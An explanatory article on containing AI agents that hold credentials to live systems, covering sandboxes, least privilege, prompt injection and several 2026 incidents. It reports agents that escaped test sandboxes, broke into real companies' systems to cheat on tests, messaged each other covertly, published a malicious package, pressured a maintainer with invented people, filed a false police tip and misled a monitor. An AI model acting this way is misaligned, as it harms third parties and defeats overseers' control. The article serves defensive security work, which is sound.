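# Containing AI agents that hold real credentials to live systems

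## What containment means when an agent can log in

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and respond to their results. Companies increasingly connect agents to live systems, also called production systems, which are the databases, cloud accounts and payment services that real customers or operations depend on. To use these systems, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove who is making a request and give access to what that party is allowed to do.

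Containment means limiting what an agent can reach and do, and enforcing those limits outside the model. Much of the work goes into limiting the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Researchers also keep models in sandboxes that should have no contact with live systems. A company that wants an agent to restart its servers can't isolate it this way, because the agent needs access to those servers to do its job.

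### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program wrapped around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns text that is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it's a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

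The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into action. Containment works between these two steps, where other software can intercept a request and reject it. The loop also has a weakness in how the model receives its input. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, so the owner's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model as a single run of text.

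Imagine an online shop that hands its night-time operations work to an agent. At three in the morning, an alert comes in that checkout is failing. The model requests the last ten minutes of checkout logs, and the program fetches them. It then requests a restart of the checkout service, but the errors continue. The logs show that the errors began just after a new release, so the model requests a rollback to the previous one. The errors stop, and the agent leaves a summary for the engineers to read later that morning.

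If all of this had happened in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the agent's code runs, the worst outcome would have been a wrecked sandbox that someone could delete and replace. But a tool call that carries a credential takes effect outside the sandbox. The shop's servers check the token, find it valid and restart checkout for real customers, however well the agent's own code is isolated. Codex has the same limit, as Bolin notes, because its sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools reached through a connector (a link between an agent and an outside service, often built on the Model Context Protocol, or MCP) have to enforce their own guardrails.

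The system receiving a request checks the credential, not the reason for the request, so a harmful action looks like a legitimate one in the records. This slows down investigators. Anyone who copies the shop's token can also use it from another machine, long after the agent has stopped running, until the shop revokes the token, which makes it stop working at once. One way to avoid this is to use a credential broker, a service that holds the real credential and adds it to approved requests so that the agent never sees it.

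### What the shop's agent could do at worst

The operations agent has three jobs and holds one credential for each.

| Credential | What the agent needs it for | The worst it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Log token | Reading the logs of every service | Copying out whatever the logs hold, including customers' names and addresses and any password a developer logged by mistake |
| Restart token | Restarting a service that has hung | Restarting checkout again and again, so that the shop can't take orders |
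| Release token | Rolling back a faulty release | Bringing back an old release with a known security hole, or one that corrupts new orders because the database has changed since |

These are the worst cases if someone at the shop issued the tokens with care. If an engineer in a hurry had instead given the restart token a ready-made administrator role, the worst case would be the deletion of the shop's servers, its order database and possibly its backups. The model would be the same, and the agent's nightly work would look exactly the same. Six security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges an agent holds directly determine the level of risk it can introduce.

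The access listed in the three rows is also riskier in combination than separately. Shoppers type into search boxes and address forms, and some of that text ends up in the logs. When the agent reads the logs with its log token, the shoppers' text enters the same prompt from which the model requests restarts and rollbacks, so a stranger could influence those requests.

### How likely a failure is, and how much it can damage

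Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown because people give agents more access as the agents become more useful. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

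A more reliable agent can be more dangerous, because the expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's first agent causes a failure on one night in a thousand, and its access is so narrow that a failure costs $1,000. The expected loss is $1 a night. A better model fails on one night in ten thousand, so the shop trusts it with an administrator role, and now a failure can cost $1 million. The expected loss has risen to $100 a night, although the agent is ten times more reliable. Even that figure understates the risk, since a shop can absorb many bad hours but may not survive losing its order database once. In one reported case of roughly this kind of loss, an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season of a TV show, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly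 deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

The likelihood of harm also does not fall cleanly as models improve. Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models can also do more damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released in April 2026.

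Anthropic argues that companies lose more and more by not using agents, so it makes sense to limit the damage an agent can do and deploy it. The six agencies are much more cautious, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can take a shop's checkout offline probably already falls outside that advice. Anthropic sells agents, so its view of the trade-off should carry somewhat less weight. Still, its case for limiting the damage doesn't depend on optimism about models, and both sides agree that agents' access needs to be restricted.

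### Three sources of trouble and three places to defend

Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into three groups. The first is the user, who may ask for something harmful out of malice or carelessness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

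The model can also misbehave by taking a harmful action that nobody asked for. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The shop's agent has a similar goal and could fail in a similar way.

The last group is outside attackers. They may target the software around the model by conventional means or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them.

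Real incidents don't always fit into just one of these categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a ready-made prompt that read like routine setup work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and in 25 repetitions Claude completed the theft 24 times. This was both an outside attack and a case of user carelessness. The defences built into the model had nothing to catch, because the instruction came from the user.

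This is a reason to prefer defences that work whoever is at fault. Anthropic names three places to put them:

- The environment in which the agent runs. Defences here include sandboxes, file permissions, narrow credentials and egress control, which limits where data and requests may go when they leave the sandbox.
- The model. Developers can train it to resist manipulation, give it standing instructions, and run classifiers that look for signs of trouble.
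- The content the agent reads. A company can choose which connectors, files and websites to let in, and can screen what they return.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers a little differently and adds one for the user. That layer includes the approval gate, where an action waits until a person, a rule or a second model allows it.

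### Why only the environment sets a hard limit

A language model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with the one behind SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to stop that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models, which only predict the next word or piece of a word from all the text so far. He therefore advises assuming the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop, this means assuming that the attacker can use all three tokens.

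Training makes attacks fail more often, but it doesn't rule them out. On one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a guard makes the right decision 99% of the time, attackers can search for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. They invite a comparison between such a guard and the processor setting that stops data from being run as code. Much of computer security depends on that setting, and it would be far less useful if it only usually worked.

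Screening the content has the same weakness. Attackers can rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a filter for known phrases will miss some. Auditing a connector doesn't help much either, since a sound connector can still deliver a document that contains malicious instructions.

The environment is different because its checks don't depend on how the model interprets a text. If the restart token carries no permission to delete, the shop's cloud platform rejects a deletion, whatever the prompt contained and whoever wrote it. Pirch and colleagues compare this with an operating system, whose core enforces its rules on every user, including one who has fallen for a scam. They want agent software to treat the model as that kind of user. This works only if the model can't interfere with the check. In all four agents they studied, however, file access control ran at the same privilege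 level as the code that processed incoming text. A rule written into the agent's instructions is weaker still, because later text can override it.

Hard limits block only the actions someone has set them to block. The restart token has to allow a restart of checkout at three in the morning, so it also allows one at noon on the busiest day of the year. A permission system of this kind can't be set to allow only wise restarts, so the shop still depends on the model's judgement, or on a person's.

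### The older ideas behind the practice

The problem of containing software predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. The obvious routes are files and messages, but Lampson noted that the program could also encode data in the bill it produces, or vary how hard it works the machine so that another program can read the signal from the machine's performance. He called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

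Lampson's rule of total isolation is enough to stop every leak: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He immediately admitted that it was impractical. Under a more workable rule, if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. An agent with credentials breaks the first rule by design, so the shop has to rely on the second. It has to trust its log store and its release system, and it should ask whether to trust or confine every connector it adds.

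Lampson was concerned that a program might leak its user's data. He noted that a program might also fail to do what its owner had promised, but set that aside, partly because the user would at least have the wrong results as evidence. In 1973 a wrong result usually had no effect until someone acted on it, but when an agent holds credentials, the wrong result may be a software release that has already gone out to customers.

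*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most for containment. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The main reason they gave for it was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", or in other words the blast radius. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this fault in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

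Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent may not be given its purpose until someone types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on a numbered issue in a software project. It needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, it needs different permissions, and by then it has read text that strangers wrote. The shop's agent is an easier case because its three jobs are the same every night.

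The third idea comes from an accident. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write there.

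The system had checked the access, as complete mediation requires, and allowed it. But the compiler held both its own authority and the user's, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records could not have supplied one for them.

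David C argues that this kind of repair isn't available for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". A programmer can separate a compiler's two authorities, but a model mixes everyone's text together before it produces a request. The post recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's text, a rule taken from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the shop applied this rule strictly, the agent would have only a shopper's privileges whenever the logs contained something a shopper had typed. It then couldn't restart anything, and the engineers would have to work nights again.

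## How it differs from sandboxing in research

Unlike the shop, a laboratory that trains or tests a model can try to seal it in a research sandbox so that the model's actions affect nothing outside.

Many of these tests measure hacking ability, under conditions very different from those a deployed agent works in. In a common format called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a machine on a simulated network and bring back a hidden piece of data. The laboratory switches off the filters that would stop a customer from trying this, because it wants to know the most the model could do in the wrong hands.

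| | Research sandbox | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To train a model, or to find out what it can do at its most dangerous | To get work done |
| Contact with live systems | None, or a few narrow exceptions such as installing software | Constant, because the work is there |
| The model's usual safeguards | Often off, so that the test measures full ability | Normally on, though some approved partners get models without all of them |
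| Starting again | Staff can delete the sandbox and build a new one | Staff can replace the agent's sandbox, but not a lost order or a sent payment |
| Who a failure harms | Nobody outside if the seal holds, and strangers if it doesn't | The company, its customers and anyone else its systems can reach |
| Who watches | Researchers, who may read the records only after the run | The company's own staff, plus any automatic checks the vendor supplies |

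The most important difference is contact with live systems. If a sandbox should be sealed, any connection to an outside address shows that something is wrong, whatever the agent was using it for. Anthropic relied on this when it searched about 481 million old transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for problems. It first scanned only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review.

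That scan would be useless on the shop's agent, which has to contact a live system to do its job. The shop's containment has to govern permitted access, letting the agent reach checkout but limiting which requests it can make there, how often and for whom. Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers, which lets Claude read live web pages, is a small example. Claude can open an address only if the user supplied it or an earlier search or fetch returned it. This makes it harder for the model to send private data out in an address it has constructed.

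A sealed sandbox is probably easier to build than containment for agents that hold live credentials. But in 2026, the seal failed at OpenAI and at one of Anthropic's test partners. That same year, agents in a British government test caused problems through an opening that the testers had left on purpose.

### A shared service, a misconfigured partner and an agreed opening

In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking test got onto the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

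The sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore ran an internal service that downloaded software packages and passed them on, and many sandboxes shared it. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to be working separately. At first they could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service, as its technical report explains.

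Under Lampson's workable rule, OpenAI had to either trust the package service or confine it too. OpenAI trusted it, but the service had its own internet connection and was not secure against the agents calling it.

Once outside, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Between 10 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

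The agents did all this to cheat on their test, having inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had already found the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they carried on for days because they had read online about a stricter grader that OpenAI wasn't using.

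OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access and didn't need to break out of the test environments to get it.

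In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by fifteen real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

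In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the transcripts that contained it. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. Claude obtained access in far fewer of those runs, so three in 141,006 is not the rate at which a model misbehaves once it has an open connection.

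The figure was very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave agents internet access in every run so that they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

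In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's case is the closest of the three to a deployed agent. The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out into the institute's other systems. The agents used an opening that the testers had agreed to, but with too few limits on what could pass through it.

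### How long the failures went unnoticed

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by the next day.

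Wiping a sandbox and starting again therefore helps a laboratory less than it seems, because it doesn't undo what a model has learned. Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' messages, but the research model had already gone through training while the message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI eventually shut down that whole family of models and locked away the files that contain them.

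The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came on 19 July, six days after the agents' main activity at Hugging Face had ended. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July.

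Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. It found the first three on 24 July, and the earliest of those dated from April. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

AISI did best. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, an alert came on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which had detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had no monitor for watching the test as it ran, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer.

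A shop would notice some failures faster than this, since customers complain when checkout stops working. It might never notice an agent copying customers' addresses out of the logs, because the agent uses its log token on the log store every night and the copying would look like routine access.

### Was it the environment or the model?

On 30 July, Anthropic initially judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment ...", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the software and arrangements around the models. The models had instructions to attack and a false assurance that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

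By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models. On 9 September, Anthropic named two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

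The revision is based mostly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

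Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems.

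The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. But isolation would only have hidden the models' faults, not fixed them. Anyone who deploys a model gets its faults without the isolation, so the September reading should worry a customer more than the July one.

### What the laboratories changed

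OpenAI had relied on a package service that, once broken, gave the agents a way out. It now argues that no single control should count as fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. If two controls each fail once in a hundred attempts, they will fail together only once in ten thousand if they are independent, but if both depend on the same server, an agent that takes over the server gets past both.

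OpenAI first removed the package service from its research sandboxes and blocked their outgoing traffic. It is now building more isolated sandboxes, each in a small virtual machine, along with network controls that should hold even if an agent compromises one workload or supporting service. It also uses its own models to attack these barriers continuously, because an unrelated change can break a working barrier.

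OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. Before July it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it hadn't run them on this test. In a later check, OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those rules were needed because the person on call let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, and a monitor would have added little if they had made the same decision again.

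Anthropic admits that it had largely been relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules:

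- Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Check all of this before every evaluation.
- Before the test begins, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
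- Tell the model what is in scope and what isn't, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access".
- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The rule about phrasing addresses a specific cause of the incidents. When a claim about the environment is false, as it was in Irregular's tests, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

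AISI is adding detailed network controls to its hacking tests, along with live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Some of this would help the shop too, though the ban on outside connections would not. The shop can tell its agent what is out of bounds, try to break its own limits before an attacker does, and give the agent an acceptable way to give up at three in the morning when neither a restart nor a rollback works.

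Anthropic doesn't apply its partner rules to customers who use models with full safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Those models have classifiers that block prohibited hacking work in real time. Anthropic also considers hacking tests unusually likely to go wrong, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards outside tests as well, and in August Anthropic was still preparing rules for partners with access to it.

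### Whether the failures carry over to deployed agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that ordinary customers face much less risk of this kind. The agents in these incidents had been told to hack something, often something impossible, with their safeguards off. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with production ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

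The improvement is believable, but its measured size is less reliable. OpenAI devised the test after the fact to examine its own product, and it covers one kind of misbehaviour on one set of tasks. The improvement also occurred with ChatGPT's own software and instructions, so a company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model with its own software and instructions can't assume it gets the same protection.

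Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many failures at scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent goes out of bounds in one run in 50 and the production set-up cuts this to one in 5,000. An agent that does one job a night would go wrong about once in 14 years, but a company that runs 5,000 jobs a day could expect about one failure a day. Ordinary jobs should provoke this behaviour less often than a hacking test does, but the results of a hacking test don't show how often it would happen in ordinary jobs.

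Anthropic's retrospective checks support the same conclusion and have similar gaps. The hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions when the coding agent works unattended, would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as not real.

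Classifiers of the first kind are built to detect hacking. If the shop's agent rolls back to an old release that corrupts new orders, it is using a valid token for its intended purpose, so a filter for malware or break-ins won't flag it.

There is also evidence that agents overstep without being told to attack anything. The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files and the sandbox blocked the links. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but the agent kept trying and eventually attacked the package service to try to reach the files, without success. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left the first message asking other agents for help. In a third case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, found no button for it, and took administrator control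 of its machine to change the time. The training process rewarded it for succeeding. These agents were running without production safeguards, but missing files and buttons are also common in ordinary office work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) adds milder cases that were closer to everyday work. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

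One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic briefed the White House and told the agencies involved. Officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents their models cause.

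Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, notes that Anthropic found these cases late too, only in a review begun in July, and takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its agents were doing at the time. The agents had been looking for information online. Anthropic conceded that its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor its agents.

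A laboratory can do that and go on testing, but a company that uses its agent to file forms would have to shut the agent down. A rule about which websites the agent may visit would not have stopped the false tip either, if the police website was on the permitted list. The company would need a control that distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form and, since the agent's job is to submit forms, a check on what it has written in them.

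## Where the agent's code runs

The shop's agent sometimes has to do more than call its three tools. To find out when the checkout errors began, the model might write a short script that counts them minute by minute, and that script has to run on some computer. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) points out that an agent running on a laptop with no isolation can typically reach whatever its user can, often including the files, the network and any credentials held in memory.

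### Four kinds of isolation

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and decides which files each program may open. Other programs send requests to the kernel, called system calls, to reach files and the network. A sandbox runs on a computer called the host, and the kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

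| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | What a failure exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Whatever the host's user can reach, or the whole host if the kernel is at fault | Almost no delay and little to set up |
| Container | The kernel | The host and the other containers on it | Little delay, but the strength depends on careful set-up |
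| Container with an intercepting kernel | The kernel, through a much narrower opening | The intercepting kernel first, and the host only after a second break | None for pure calculation, heavy for some work with files |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any folder or network link that someone opens | The host and any other virtual machines on it | The highest overhead, though small ones start quickly |

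Operating-system restrictions are rules that the kernel applies to a program and everything that program starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses those built into macOS and a Linux tool called bubblewrap. By default, its commands can write only in the current project folder but can read almost the whole computer. A password file elsewhere on the disk therefore stays readable unless someone adds its folder to a list of exclusions. Operating-system restrictions are attractive because they start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool of this kind, aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds, because a container adds too much overhead for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

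A container gives code its own view of the files, the running programs and the network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that one flaw in that kernel is enough to let the code escape. A careful set-up cuts the container off from the network, makes its main file system read-only, caps its memory and runs the code without administrator rights.

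gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, so malicious code has to break gVisor first and then gets only limited access to the real kernel. The cost depends on the work. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, pure calculation runs at full speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run as much as 200 times slower. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed file reads by 20 to 40%. Neither delay mattered much, because the model took between half a second and three seconds to respond. The shop's agent also spends most of its time waiting for a model.

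A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it and uses processor features to isolate it from the host, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel doesn't directly endanger the host's kernel. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines called microVMs, can start one in under an eighth of a second. It also leaves out unnecessary simulated devices, which gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws.

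This order of strength is only rough. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines excellent if they are set up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine depends heavily on the quality of its hypervisor and simulated devices.

Even a virtual machine may not contain a model that is good at hacking. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a developer's computer. Dinaburg reports three escapes, the last after rebuilding the virtualisation software from its newest version. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

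Dinaburg had told the model to escape, and it had hours to try, so the test can't show how often an agent with an ordinary job would try. But the agents at OpenAI attacked a package service when a spreadsheet task got stuck, so a company shouldn't rely on its agent never trying. The company should patch the host quickly and keep nothing valuable on it.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has published the designs behind three of its products. It chose among them largely based on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

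In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. The container's files disappear when the session ends. This setup limits the damage the code can do, but Claude can also do less, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files. Most of Anthropic's security work before launch was traditional work to protect its own servers from the code and customers from each other.

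Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because a coding agent is of little use without the developer's files and tools. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user was a developer who could read the commands and already installed software written by strangers several times a week. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Code rarely has to ask permission within those limits, and prompts fell by 84%.

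Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't read commands. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds every temporary file and deletes it. An office worker who sees that line in a dialog box has no basis for approving or rejecting it, so the prompt interrupts them without providing a real check. Anthropic therefore put Cowork inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer and kept credentials outside it. The virtual machine's boundary doesn't depend on the user's approval. The user chooses a folder to share and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

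A weaker sandbox is tolerable when a competent person decides on the exceptions. Otherwise, the sandbox has to contain the agent by itself. The shop's agent needs the same kind of sandbox as the office workers, because its engineers can understand any command but won't be awake to review one at three in the morning.

Anthropic has since moved much of Cowork off users' computers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a session now runs by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the local virtual machine remains only for existing desktop deployments. The design resembles claude.ai's, but while the desktop app is online, Cowork can still reach folders the user has connected. The tradeoff is that Cowork works on those files on Anthropic's servers instead of on the user's device.

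### Failures before the trust prompt

Sandboxes and permission prompts do not protect against code that runs before they take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything.

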